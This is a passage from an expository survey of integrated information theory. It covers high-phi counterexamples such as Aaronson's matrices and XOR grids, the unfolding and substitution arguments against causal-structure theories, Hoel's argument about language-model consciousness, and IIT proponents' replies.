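With V, phi could be 6.9 or 13.8 bits, depending on which tied cut one picks. With W, the only cut selected is the one that keeps equal rows together, so phi is 2 log₂ 11, or 6.9 bits.

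Aaronson proves that, in the general case, any lopsided cut of W loses more information per unit than an even split that keeps the pairs together, so phi is (n/2) log₂ p, half of what the system can hold. He suggests n = 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could handle. Since p has to exceed n, phi would then be more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Doubling the rows, which Aaronson called an "ironic little hack", gave the system a definite, large phi by making the two halves depend on each other less.

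### One pass through the matrix, or many

A device that reads n inputs, multiplies them by W and stops is a feedforward network, so its phi is zero under the 2014 and 2023 versions. Aaronson responded by applying W repeatedly, taking x to Wx, then Wx to W²x, and so on. He wrote that the integrated information "should then be the same", but did not calculate it under the newer versions.

The 2023 rules can be applied by hand to the small example with the original matrix V, when the four units feed their outputs back to themselves. The present state determines each unit's next value. If noise replaces even one of a unit's inputs from the others, all 11 values become equally likely, and the loss is log₂ 11, or 3.46 ibits. Replacing all three inputs loses no more, so the lowest loss per severed connection is 3.46/3, or 1.15 ibits. Isolating a single unit gives this figure, and so does isolating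 all four, which loses 13.8 ibits over 12 connections. The rules break the tie by choosing the larger total loss, as they did for the photodiode, so system phi is 13.8 ibits. A subset of k units can lose at most 3.46k ibits, so no subset has a higher system phi and the four units form a complex. The same argument gives a system phi of n log₂ p for larger versions.

The doubled matrix W sends 121 different states to each state it can reach, so the present state narrows the past only to 121 possibilities. The 2023 formula multiplies the loss on the cause side by the probability of the selected past state, which is 1/121, and this lowers system phi to about 0.11 ibits. The penalty grows quickly with n. The 2023 formula therefore gives a very high score to the matrix that Aaronson had to repair under his own formula, and almost zero to W, the repaired version.

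Phi depends just as much on the layout of the hardware. Unrolling the four units over ten steps gives 44 units in eleven rows, with each row computing V times the row before. The last row holds the same numbers the looped units would hold after ten steps, but the network's phi is zero.

### Sparse circuits

Each output of V depends on all n inputs, but real logic gates have few inputs. A chip therefore computes Vx through many intermediate gates, and IIT applies phi to those gates and their wires. Tononi made this point in reply, remarking, as Aaronson reports in *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, that the matrix is a mathematical abstraction with no phi and that only circuits applying it have one. Aaronson had anticipated the objection and proposed circuits in which every gate takes input from only a few others.

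Low-density parity-check codes are one source of such circuits. A parity-check code adds bits to a message so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of ones, and a receiver who finds a group with an odd number knows there is an error. "Low-density" means that each group contains only a few bits. Even so, the groups overlap in a way that makes any large set of outputs depend heavily on any large set of inputs.

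The general idea behind this is the expander graph, a sparse network that cannot be split into two large parts without cutting many wires. Aaronson's version has n nodes on the left and n on the right, and every group of k left-hand nodes connects to at least (1 + ε)k nodes on the right, or to all n if that is fewer, where ε is a fixed positive number. Three wires per node are enough, however large n becomes. Random wiring or an algebraic construction can produce such a graph. Placing an XOR gate at each node, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on, gives a simple circuit in which information from any sizeable group of gates spreads widely.

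Aaronson proved his value of phi only for the matrix W. For sparse circuits, he said he felt safe asserting that someone could, with some work, build one with a provably large phi. Most of that work would be ruling out unbalanced cuts. Suppose ten gates among a million link mainly to one another. The cut around that clump could then have the fewest bits crossing it relative to the clump's size, and phi would be those few bits, however well connected the rest of the circuit was. Expansion makes such clumps unlikely but does not guarantee a large phi.

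A commenter on the post objected that an expander needs so many long wires that they may not fit in the available space. Aaronson replied that the brain has the same problem, because its processing happens in the grey matter near the surface and the white matter beneath is mostly wiring.

### Grids and lines

A flat grid avoids the wiring problem because each gate connects only to its neighbours. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted that expanders are conscious and held that a two-dimensional square grid of XOR gates is too. Aaronson estimated the grid's phi at about the square root of n, and that of a one-dimensional line at a constant. Both estimates are for his own formula, and he did not write out a derivation.

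When a square grid of n gates is cut down the middle, only the gates along the cut, about √n on each side, depend on the other half. Each receives one bit from across the cut, so the cut removes about 2√n bits. Cutting off a smaller region removes more information per gate, because smaller regions have more boundary for their size. A grid of a million gates would therefore have a phi of about 2,000 bits. When a line of gates is cut in the middle, only one gate on each side has a neighbour across the cut, so the cut removes 2 bits however long the line is.

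Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, offers the grid as an even simpler counterexample than the matrix, since a grid with enough gates would have a far higher phi than the brain. Phi is proportional only to √n, where n is the number of gates, so a phi of a billion bits would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ gates. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, calls such a grid impractically large. He also points out that its gates can all be at 0 and stay there. Phi is still proportional to √n when nothing in the grid changes, because the formula depends on what the gates would do if their neighbours were different.

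#### The estimates under the later versions

Aaronson's estimates do not apply to the 2014 version of the theory. That version measures a cut by how much the cut changes the system's concepts, and any subset of gates can form a concept, so counting the gates along the boundary is not enough to estimate phi. By Aaronson's account, Tononi affirmed that the grid was conscious under the theory, but the two did not settle how its phi grows.

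Under the 2023 version, the scores still have an upper bound. Noise on any input of an XOR gate makes its next state random, which removes 1 ibit, and further noise on the same gate removes nothing more. The loss on the effect side, in ibits, is therefore the number of gates that lose an input. Cutting a system of n units in half in both directions severs about n²/2 possible connections, because the 2023 version counts every pair of units that the cut separates, whether or not they are wired together. In a line, only two gates lose an input, so this cut loses 4/n² ibits per connection. The weakest cut can lose no more per connection than this, and *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) gives n(n − 1) as the largest number of connections that any cut can sever. System phi is therefore below 4 ibits for a line of any length. In a square grid, 2√n gates lose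 an input, and the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 4√n ibits.

Whether a grid comes near that ceiling depends on how far its update merges states, which Aaronson's formula does not take into account. If each gate reads its four neighbours but not itself, a square grid with m gates on a side has 2ᵐ possible predecessors for every state it can reach, and the cause side shrinks by that factor, as it did for the matrix W. A ten-by-ten grid of this kind has a system phi of at most 40/1,024, or about 0.04 ibits. If each gate also reads its own state, the merging disappears for some sizes, including sides of 3, 7, 15 and 31. In large grids of that kind, system phi grows in proportion to √n, because any cut that separates two sizeable regions must cross a boundary of about that length. This does not settle whether the whole grid scores higher than each of its parts, as it must to be a complex.

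#### A ring with an enormous structure Phi

Mayeux (2026) studies a ring of N units in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*. Each unit turns on when an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two clockwise neighbours. He proves that for every N of at least 8 that is not a multiple of 3, the whole ring is a complex under the 2023 version of the theory. Its system phi is at least 4 ibits, and every smaller set of its units scores below 4. When N is a multiple of 3, the update sends some different states to the same next state, and the proof does not apply.

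The ceiling argument also applies to the ring. Cutting the ring in half removes an input from each of four gates, so system phi is below 8 ibits at every size. This supports Aaronson's estimate that a one-dimensional arrangement has a bounded score, at least for system phi.

The 2023 version measures the quantity of consciousness by structure Phi, however, and here the ring behaves very differently. With all units on, Mayeux proves that

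$$\Phi \;\ge\; 2^{\lfloor N^2/8\rfloor}\cdot\frac{2^{-N}}{2N}-1$$

which is more than 26 million ibits for 20 units and more than 10⁴⁶ for 40. The growth comes from stretches of neighbouring units. Every stretch of three or more has an irreducible cause and effect of its own, so it counts as a distinction, and at least N²/8 of these stretches run through any given unit. Any collection of two or more distinctions that share a unit in the same state forms a relation. The number of such collections roughly doubles with each additional stretch. Each relation may add only a tiny amount, but there are so many that the total explodes.

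Mayeux checked both theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely. Language models wrote much of the formal text, and the result still depends on his formal definitions matching the published theory. The preprint is also very new. The result covers a ring, not an open line, but it undermines Aaronson's contrast between a grid with a great deal of consciousness and a line with hardly any. A one-dimensional arrangement of gates can have a system phi of less than 8 ibits and a structure Phi of at least 10^46.

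The 2023 version may also rank these circuits differently from Aaronson's formula. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that structure Phi can grow even faster than in the ring, and they expect the highest values in densely connected, grid-like systems. They argue that randomly wired systems lack the symmetry that very large values require. A random expander scores higher than a grid on Aaronson's formula but could well have lower structure Phi.

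### Giving any function a high phi

Doerig and colleagues need circuits like these for their trick of inserting a high-phi device into a feedforward network and then undoing its effect. They list expander graphs, XOR grids, Vandermonde matrices and large random networks as devices that can raise phi without limit. If the device applies a function g to the signal, and $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$ are the parts of the original computation before and after it, the network's overall function F stays the same:

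$$F = f_\beta \circ g^{-1} \circ g \circ f_\alpha$$

read from right to left. The doubled matrix W cannot serve as g, because it sends many signals to the same result, but V qualifies.

A looped device also retains traces of earlier signals, which the reversing stage has to remove. Suppose the four-unit device with p = 11 adds each new signal $x_t$ to V times its last state, so that its state is $y_t = V y_{t-1} + x_t$. The reversing stage can then recover the signal as $x_t = y_t - V y_{t-1}$, using the device's present state and a copy delayed by one step. Neither the delay nor the calculation requires a loop. For example, if the last state was (1, 0, 0, 0), then V turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1). A signal of (3, 0, 5, 2) makes the new state (4, 1, 6, 3), and subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1) recovers the signal.

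Under the 2023 version of the theory, the device is a complex with a system phi of 13.8 ibits, and a device of n units has a system phi of n log₂ p ibits. A builder can therefore implement the same function with a phi of zero or with an arbitrarily high phi, whether the system is a spam filter or one that reports its own experiences.

The next stage undoes all of the device's work, so one might object that the device is idle. Doerig and colleagues avoid this objection with another construction, borrowed from reservoir computing. Inputs drive a large recurrent network with fixed connections, called the reservoir, and a feedforward stage learns to produce the desired output from the reservoir's activity. A high-phi device used as the reservoir would do part of the computing. The argument requires the device's activity to be rich enough, which Doerig and colleagues do not demonstrate for any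 particular device. A reservoir usually also needs the effect of old inputs to fade, which never happens in a device built on V.

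## The case that these verdicts make the theory false or untestable

Networks that behave identically can have a phi of zero or a phi as high as their builder likes, so Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment can support IIT. They apply the argument to every causal structure theory, including recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual experience begins only when higher visual areas send signals back to the lower areas that first received the image.

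### Four premises and a choice

Researchers cannot observe another person's experience, so they ask about it. In a masking experiment, they flash an arrow and then a second shape. When the gap between them is short enough, people say they never saw the arrow. In a binocular rivalry experiment, researchers show a picture of a cat to one eye and a house to the other. People report seeing one picture at a time, with a switch every few seconds. In both cases, the evidence is a report or a measurement that researchers have already checked against reports.

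Doerig and colleagues treat such an experiment as an input-output function, with pictures going in and reports coming out. If the researchers also stimulate the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses, that is just more input. The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on subjective reports.
2. For every recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
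3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot take brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are still trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

Suppose a defender of IIT tests a recurrent system and its reports match the theory's predictions. A functionally equivalent feedforward network would give the same reports. If she accepts the feedforward network's reports, a system with zero phi is conscious and the theory is false. If she rejects them because its phi is zero, she is using the theory to decide which evidence counts, and no report could be evidence against it. Doerig and colleagues call this circular and conclude that the theory falls outside empirical science.

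Supporters of recurrent processing theory, or of an earlier formula for phi, could likewise use their own view to dismiss a different set of reports. Each group would then have its own definition of consciousness, and no observation could decide between them.

Supporters of IIT cite evidence that a practical stand-in for phi is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake. Doerig and colleagues reply that one could build a network that behaves as if awake with a phi of zero, and another that behaves as if asleep with a very high phi. They conclude that high phi is neither necessary nor sufficient for the results the theory is supposed to explain, and call this a double dissociation. They make the same argument about the main evidence for recurrent processing theory, an experiment in which activity in the first visual area of the cortex rose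 after about 100 milliseconds when people saw a figure against its background, but not when a mask or anaesthetic kept them from seeing it. They argue that a feedforward network could give the same reports without any returning signals.

Doerig and colleagues accept that a proxy for phi may work as a consciousness meter in humans, since waking human brains probably integrate more information for reasons of efficiency. Such a meter only needs a steady correlation within one species. But IIT claims an identity that holds for every physical system, and the twin networks give the same reports while differing in phi.

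Doerig and colleagues use the same reasoning against a more modest approach defended by the philosopher David Chalmers. He proposes looking for principles that link people's reports to properties of their brains, without claiming to observe experience directly. They answer that no such principle can link reports to causal structure, because infinitely many structures produce the same reports. This conclusion is too strong if the principle is meant only for humans. Their own remarks about consciousness meters allow such a link among humans, though it would not extend to every possible machine.

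### The implant and the rain

Nobody will ever meet a person with a completely unfolded brain, so Doerig and colleagues also describe a smaller change, in which a surgeon replaces the areas of a woman's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends out the same trains of electrical pulses as the old tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says that she hears the drizzle of the rain and that it is music to her ears, and she does equally well in every hearing experiment.

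According to IIT, her experience depends on the physical causes and effects among the units, and the operation has changed these. The implant may still be part of her consciousness, since a loop can run from it through the rest of her brain and back, but the theory would generally predict a different experience. A defender of IIT therefore has to say that her hearing may have changed or disappeared although she sincerely denies it, and neither she nor anyone who tests her could find out whether it had.

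The example works well because most of the woman's brain is still in place, so she can compare the new sound of rain with the one she remembers. Doerig and colleagues admit that the sound areas may not be isolated enough for such a replacement, and say that one could unfold the whole brain instead. The argument remains valid, but it loses much of its intuitive force because no original part is left to make the comparison.

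### A report of a cat and an experience of ham

Under IIT, the reports also don't reliably match what a system experiences. The recurrent device that Doerig and colleagues insert into a feedforward network could be smelling ham while the network reports seeing the cat in a binocular rivalry experiment. If someone replaced the device with one whose structure IIT identifies with seeing a cat, the report would match the predicted experience, but only by coincidence.

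A defender of IIT can reply that the report does not come from the device. The device smells ham, and an unconscious mechanism beside it produces words about a cat, so nobody is misdescribing their own experience. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a system's words can be about something other than the experience inside it. Researchers who test IIT on people assume that a person's words describe the experience of the complex in her brain, which the theory's formula does not guarantee.

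A feedforward twin resembles a philosopher's zombie, but Doerig and colleagues say their argument differs from the zombie argument in two ways. Theirs applies only to explanations of consciousness in terms of causal structure, while the zombie argument is against every physical or functional explanation. Because unfolding changes how the parts connect but preserves the function, they think it favours functionalism. They also point out that one can reject the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, whereas the existence of unfolded networks is a mathematical fact, and engineers could build small ones.

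The mathematics shows that the twins exist and behave identically, and only a causal structure theory gives a reason to say that they lack experience. The zombie argument assumes that the twins are unconscious, but Doerig and colleagues do not need to assume anything about the twins' experience, because they derive their dilemma from what a defender of IIT must say about it.

### Changing the prediction while the report stays fixed

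Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the trouble lies in the way researchers test theories of consciousness, and that IIT is only one casualty. Their substitution argument starts from a general description of a test. An experiment on a physical system produces a dataset $o$. One part of it, $o_i$, describes the inside of the system, as a brain scan does. Another part, $o_r$, contains the reports or other behaviour. The theory uses $o_i$ to predict an experience, or a range of possible experiences, written pred(o). The experimenter uses $o_r$ to infer an experience, written inf(o). The theory and the experimenter disagree when

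$$\mathrm{inf}(o)\notin \mathrm{pred}(o)$$

that is, when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. Either the theory or the inference must then be wrong.

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Because the reports are the same, the experimenter infers the same experience for both systems. The theory's predictions for the two systems are ranges of experience that do not overlap, so the inferred experience can fall within at most one of them. The theory and the inference must therefore disagree about at least one system.

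A crude theory on which a system is conscious exactly when its phi is above zero shows the possible combinations:

| Behaviour | Phi | Inferred from behaviour | Predicted from phi | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Above zero | Conscious | Conscious | Yes |
| Awake | Zero | Conscious | Unconscious | No |
| Asleep | Above zero | Unconscious | Conscious | No |
| Asleep | Zero | Unconscious | Unconscious | Yes |

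If a builder can produce all four kinds of system, there is a disagreement for each kind of behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel prove that this happens for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions, provided that any internal data can occur together with any report. They call this second condition independence. An artificial neural network satisfies it, they argue, because one can add or rewire its hidden units without changing its output. Unfolding is one of many such substitutions. Their other examples are general-purpose computers and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a simple rule.

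Their theorem states that, given independence, either the theory is already falsified or "every single inference operation is wrong". The proof shows only that, for each report, the theory and the inference give conflicting results for some possible system. If the theory is right, the inference fails for that system but may succeed for others. "I am awake" could be true when a person says it and false when her feedforward twin produces the same words. The theorem is therefore a problem for people who want one rule for reading reports that works for every system.

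Kleiner and Hoel consider limiting the rule to humans and give two objections. The first is that researchers also infer consciousness from the behaviour of other animals, including cephalopods such as octopuses, whose nervous systems are very unlike the human one. The second is that human brains alone may allow substitutions, especially when an experimenter stimulates them, that change the internal data but not the report. The second objection would be more damaging because it would apply even to the restricted rule, but Kleiner and Hoel say only that such changes are probable and do not work out an example.

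#### When the prediction depends on the report

A theorist could avoid these disagreements by tying the prediction to the report. Kleiner and Hoel call the two strictly dependent when some function f gives the prediction data from the report data in every conceivable case:

$$o_i=f(o_r)$$

The simplest example is a theory on which a system is conscious whenever it behaves as if awake. The fourth column of the table would then be a copy of the third, and no result could produce a disagreement. The opposite theory, on which only sleeping systems are conscious, would also be strictly dependent, but it would disagree with every inference. One can judge either theory from the design of the experiment, without running the experiment. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that a strictly dependent theory is either already falsified or unfalsifiable.

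Other sciences do not seem to have this problem. Kleiner and Hoel give the example of temperature, where a physicist can infer the average kinetic energy of the molecules from one measurement and take a separate reading from a thermometer. They say that the thermometer gives independent access to temperature, whereas the physical system alone determines a person's reports. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because molecules also determine the thermometer reading. A better explanation is that replacing one classical gas with another cannot change the average energy of the molecules' movement from place to place while leaving the thermometer reading the same. The laws of physics tie the two together, and no known law ties reports to phi in the same way.

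Kleiner and Hoel see two ways to avoid this problem. The prediction and the report could depend on each other without the report determining the prediction. They call this lenient dependency, but they knew of no theory that achieved it. Or experience could alter physical events in ways that physics alone would not predict, and researchers could look for those effects.

### The demand that encodings should not matter

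Hanson and Walker conclude from their same-size twins that every measure of consciousness should give the same score to two systems with the same state-transition diagram.

Hanson and Walker think that an internal state gets its meaning from its place among the other states. In a coin counter, "three coins so far" is the state that comes after two coins and before four. A circuit can store it as 110 or as 101 without changing that meaning, but phi can change with the choice. They therefore ask what the system with positive phi experiences, as it goes through its states, that its twin does not. They also argue that evolution could not select for phi as such, because an organism survives by what it computes and the same computation can come with or without phi. This argument only works for computations that can run on the same number of units with or without feedback. Others need more units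 without feedback, as Hanson and Walker acknowledge, and selection could then favour feedback because it saves units.

They leave the choice between the functional view and the phenomenological one to other researchers. In a later paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) describe the drawbacks of each choice. They design two three-bit coin counters for a tollbooth. One has feedback and a positive phi in all eight states, and the other is an ordinary binary counter with a phi of zero.

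One can describe the tollbooth by its eight states and their order, by the bits that encode each state, or by the gates that update the bits. IIT calculates phi from the encoding. Researchers normally infer consciousness from behaviour such as sleep or speech, which depends only on the order of the states. If the inference comes from behaviour, IIT must be wrong about one of the two tollbooths. If it comes from the encoding, one needs a reason to think that the encoding affects experience. The only available reason is IIT itself, so the test would assume the theory it is meant to check. Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's supporters of relying on sleep and reports in the laboratory, but on the circuit when explaining why a system that behaves identically is unconscious.

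Their general rule is that a change that doesn't affect the inference must not affect the prediction either. They allow the inference to come from sources other than behaviour, and mention energy efficiency as a possible lower-level clue. They offer group complexity as an example of a measure that obeys the rule. It is calculated by decomposing a system into the cascade described by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. All circuits with the same state-transition diagram have the same group complexity, but evidence could still count against the measure, for instance if group complexity rose when a subject fell asleep. They doubt that such a simple number could capture experience.

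Group complexity may also be less safe than they suggest. An unrolled twin has a different state-transition diagram from its original, so the two may differ in group complexity even though they give the same outputs for as many steps as the builder chose. If researchers infer consciousness from behaviour in experiments of limited length, the rule requires a measure to give the same result for all systems that behave alike. Such a measure risks being trivial in Kleiner and Hoel's sense.

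### Whether functionalist theories escape

Doerig and colleagues claim that their argument does not affect functionalist theories. Their main example is global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a shared workspace in the brain makes it available to many other processes. Neuroscientists usually describe the workspace as a heavily looped network in the frontal and parietal cortex, but Doerig and colleagues sketch one without loops. Two feedforward networks process information from two senses and pass it to a third, which preserves it by copying it from layer to layer. Other networks can read it at any layer, so it remains available to all of them. A workspace theorist who insisted that the loops were essential would hold a causal structure theory, and the argument would apply to her.

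The sketch shows that a workspace can survive unfolding, but a workspace does not survive replacement by a lookup table. Such a table lists the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs, so a device that uses it only has to find the right row and has no workspace. One can therefore rewrite the four premises with "workspace" in place of "loop". For every system with a workspace, there is another without one that behaves the same way for a chosen number of steps. The workspace theorist must either believe the device's reports, which makes her theory false, or reject them because the device has no workspace. Doerig and colleagues call that reasoning circular when a defender of IIT uses it.

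A lookup table is far less practical than an unrolled network. For a device with one on/off input, a table that covers 300 steps needs 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. Unrolling a network of ten units for 300 steps takes 3,010 units. But Doerig and colleagues say their argument does not depend on anyone finding or building an unfolded brain, so they cannot dismiss the table as impractical.

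*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) considers replacing a system's program with the shortest one that computes the same function. Every computable function has such a program, though there is no general way to find it. Hoel says that the inference about whether a system is conscious depends only on its input-output function, so the swap leaves that inference unchanged. If the swap changes a theory's verdict, the verdict conflicts with the inference. If no such swap could ever change the verdict, then the verdict also depends only on the function, and Hoel concludes that the theory is trivial. He applies this argument to higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The shortest program may represent things quite differently from the original.

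Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues the opposite. He claims to prove that a very broad class of functionalist theories, which he calls "Level-1", has no substitutions, meaning that any change that preserves the report data would also preserve the prediction. Hoel argues that such defences avoid falsification by making the theory trivial.

This answer does not work as it stands for a theory about behaviour other than reports. In masking experiments, people who deny seeing the first arrow still respond faster when the second shape points the same way. A theory that counts anything that speeds up a response as conscious would refer only to inputs and outputs, yet these people's reports contradict it. So a theory can depend entirely on the input-output function and still be tested, provided the experimenter infers what is conscious from only part of the behaviour.

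This escape creates a problem for the functionalist. If the evidence is only a report, some device could give the same report and lack the function that matters. A recording of the woman with the implant would also mention the drizzle, but nobody would count that against a theory on which recordings are unconscious, because people know how a recording produces its words. What a report is evidence for therefore depends partly on where it comes from, and the argument against IIT leaves this out. Dismissing the feedforward twin still takes a better reason than dismissing the recording, since the twin would answer every question the original would.

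### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel accepts that functionalist theories face the same dilemma and uses it to argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. He means a basic model whose connections no longer change once people start using it. His argument goes as follows:

1. A theory is trivial if its predictions cannot come apart from what experimenters infer from behaviour. Assume that trivial theories are false.
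2. A lookup table does no processing of any interest, so a theory that calls it conscious can only be relying on its input-output function. Such a theory is trivial, so the table is not conscious.
3. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer can match the language model's responses as closely as one likes, and a lookup table can match that network.
4. Any non-trivial theory on which the model is conscious must therefore rely on a property that is lost somewhere between the model and the table, such as its many layers.
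5. Experimenters infer consciousness in such systems from their responses, which are the same for all three. A theory that relies on the lost property gives different verdicts on the same evidence, which falsifies it.
6. So every theory that calls the model conscious is trivial or falsified, and the model is not conscious.

Hoel thinks this argument does not apply to people, because they keep learning. A basic chatbot receives the whole conversation again with each new message, and the same text always gives the same probabilities for its reply. A person changes with every exchange, so a fixed table could not replace her in an experiment that tests learning. Hoel also denies that a theory based on learning would be trivial, because a brain can change without any immediate effect on behaviour, and the theory would then predict a difference that experimenters cannot yet see. He presents continual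 learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and leaves open whether models are conscious during training.

The fifth step is the weakest because it conflicts with the second. If the table is not conscious, a theory that calls the model conscious and the table unconscious is right about the table, and the mistake is to infer consciousness from the table's fluent answers. Hoel nevertheless counts the disagreement between the theory and that inference against the theory. He cannot treat it as settled that the table has no experience and also use its answers to refute a theory that agrees. He fairly asks for a reason, independent of any theory, to trust the model's answers more than the simpler network's. If nobody can give one, the theory lacks support, but that does not make it false.

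The assumption that trivial theories are false is also doubtful, since an untestable claim can be true. Hoel says that readers who reject it can replace "a non-conscious system" with "a system for which there are no non-trivial theories". The argument then supports a conclusion about what science can test, and the model might still be conscious.

The claim about lookup tables does not hold for IIT. IIT applies to the physical device that stores the table, so it could give different verdicts on two devices that store the same table. A theory that called one of them conscious would be relying on the device's hardware as well as its input-output function. IIT would still face the first half of the dilemma, since the two devices produce the same outputs.

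It is also unclear whether learning protects humans. A device could record everything it receives and look up that history in an enormous table. It could then give different answers to the same question on different days, and for a limited time it could match a person who learns. Hoel replies that this device takes its history as an additional input, so it is not a true substitute. But that depends on whether the record counts as an input or as part of the device. If it is part of the device, a chatbot together with its stored conversation also answers the same message differently at different times. Hoel acknowledges that he has ruled out only static substitutes for learning systems.

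## The case that the verdicts are sound

Proponents of IIT accept that a feedforward twin does everything its original does, but they deny that this is evidence that it has the same experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, summarize this view as "being is not doing". They hold that an experience is a structure that exists at a given moment for the one who has it, whereas a function is something a system does over time, as an observer would describe it. The three coin counters perform the same function with different structures, so on this view there is no reason to expect them to have the same experience.

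People can also experience a great deal while doing nothing. Tononi and Koch give the example of a dreamer, who lies still and silent and may be vividly conscious. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, add surgical patients. Some patients given ketamine describe vivid dreams afterwards, and some who seem unconscious respond to commands if the anaesthetist leaves one arm unparalysed. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether an unresponsive person is conscious. But researchers learned of these experiences because somebody eventually described them or moved an arm. A feedforward twin provides no such later evidence, because its reports keep matching the original's for as long as its builder chose.

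The twin is also the opposite case, behaviour without experience, and human examples of that are hard to find. Tononi and Koch mention sleepwalkers who walk and speak, but say only that it is doubtful whether they experience anything. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, argues that people need some awareness for most purposeful behaviour. In the studies she relies on, participants graded what they saw on a scale they had helped to construct. When they reported no experience, their guesses about a faint image were no better than chance, and even the subtle speeding-up of responses disappeared. She attributes contrary results, such as those from some masking experiments, largely to crude "seen" or "unseen" ratings and to researchers picking out the "unseen" trials afterwards. Some of those trials get a low rating by accident, so the participants were more aware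 than the ratings suggest.

If Boly is right, healthy people hardly ever do what the twin is supposed to do all the time. A functionalist could take that as a reason to think the twin is conscious. Boly instead explains the link in humans by the limited resources of evolved brains, and the verdict on the twin has to come from the theory.

Proponents published that verdict years before Doerig and colleagues used it against the theory in their 2019 unfolding argument. In May 2014, Tononi and Koch listed feedforward networks among the things that are not conscious, and Oizumi and colleagues published their matched pair of networks the same year. Proponents therefore didn't add the zero score to escape the objection, but the score still needs independent support.

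### Testing the theory on people who know what they experience

Albantakis, a proponent of IIT, holds that researchers can validate a theory of consciousness only through their own experience and that of healthy people who can report theirs. For example, a woman looking at a screen might say that she saw a flash on the left. She knows whether she saw it, so her words describe an experience she has. A researcher can then ask whether the theory, applied to her brain, predicts that experience. A functionally equivalent feedforward system would say the same words but, according to IIT, would have no experience to describe.

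Albantakis used this asymmetry to answer Kleiner and Hoel in a 2020 essay, *Unfolding the Substitution Argument*. As she restates it, the argument works only if we don't let first-person experience validate the reports of healthy adults. A substituted system would lack that validation. On her account, a defender of IIT has a reason to trust human reports that does not come from IIT and does not extend to the twin's reports. Each researcher knows their own experience directly, and other people resemble the researcher in both behaviour and brain, whereas the twin does so only in behaviour.

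Ellia and colleagues, including Tononi, Boly and Albantakis, object more broadly that critics require the thing being explained to be objective, when only the explanation has to be. A scientific explanation is objective in that anyone can check it by observing and manipulating things. Ellia and colleagues argue that someone who explains only reports, attention and memory has explained what people can do with an experience but not how it feels. They also think this approach gets the evidence backwards. In their view, people can report experiences because they have them, so "I am seeing it, so I can say it" makes sense, whereas "I say it, so I must be seeing it" is absurd.

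Ellia and colleagues give the example of dashed ovals flashing on a dark screen. When five ovals appear, a viewer can say where each one was. When dozens appear at once, she can say only that there were many. An investigator who relied only on reports would conclude that she never experiences more than a handful of ovals against a vague background. But five ovals have ten distances between them, and she could not list all ten after a brief flash. Ellia and colleagues argue that she could not have seen the ovals in their places without experiencing the distances, so her experience contained more than she could report. The investigator could reply that her brain may register five positions and work out a distance only when somebody asks for it. The example therefore gives a reason to believe in unreported experience but does not prove that it exists.

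Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2019 that the unfolding argument assumes a functionalist or behaviourist view of the evidence. Negro (2020), another defender of the theory, traced the dispute to a disagreement over whether research should begin with the subject's own experience or with measurements that anyone can take.

Albantakis and colleagues move from healthy adults to everything else by what they call an inference to a good explanation. They judge an explanation by how many facts it covers and how precisely, whether it is simple, whether it is consistent with itself and with other knowledge, and whether it makes testable predictions. Their model case is the belief that a world exists outside one's own mind. Nobody can step outside their experience to check this belief, but it explains why experience is so regular, and the alternative explains nothing. In the same way, they expect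 that a theory that explained human experience in detail would justify conclusions about infants, octopuses and computers. Albantakis concludes that the choice between IIT and functionalism will depend on which explains human consciousness better, not on the development of ever more sophisticated machines.

### The twin's own testimony

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that an experience enters science only through reports, brain activity and the relations between them. The woman may be certain that she saw the flash, but the researchers learn of her certainty through another report. Her twin would make the same report and, if asked, would say that it had checked its own experience and found the flash there. Herzog and colleagues also object to treating first-person experience as ground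 truth, arguing that scientists support theories with data and that nobody can claim to know the truth before having the data.

They are right that the private check adds nothing to the evidence researchers share, but experiments can still bear on IIT. Doerig and colleagues' first premise is that research on consciousness depends on subjective reports, so both sides assume that healthy adults mostly describe their experience correctly. Given that assumption, researchers can test whether IIT correctly predicts which parts of the brain matter for consciousness and when consciousness fades. If a clear prediction failed in healthy adults, proponents could not dismiss the reports, because they have named those reports as the test.

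Tests on people, however, cannot separate IIT from a rival theory that agrees with it about people but disagrees about functionally equivalent networks. On one such theory, experience depends on some function that human brains happen to carry out with highly integrated circuits. Healthy adults have both the function and the circuits. Their reports could favour IIT over this rival only if someone changed the circuits, kept the function the same and still got a different report, but a different report would itself suggest that the function had changed.

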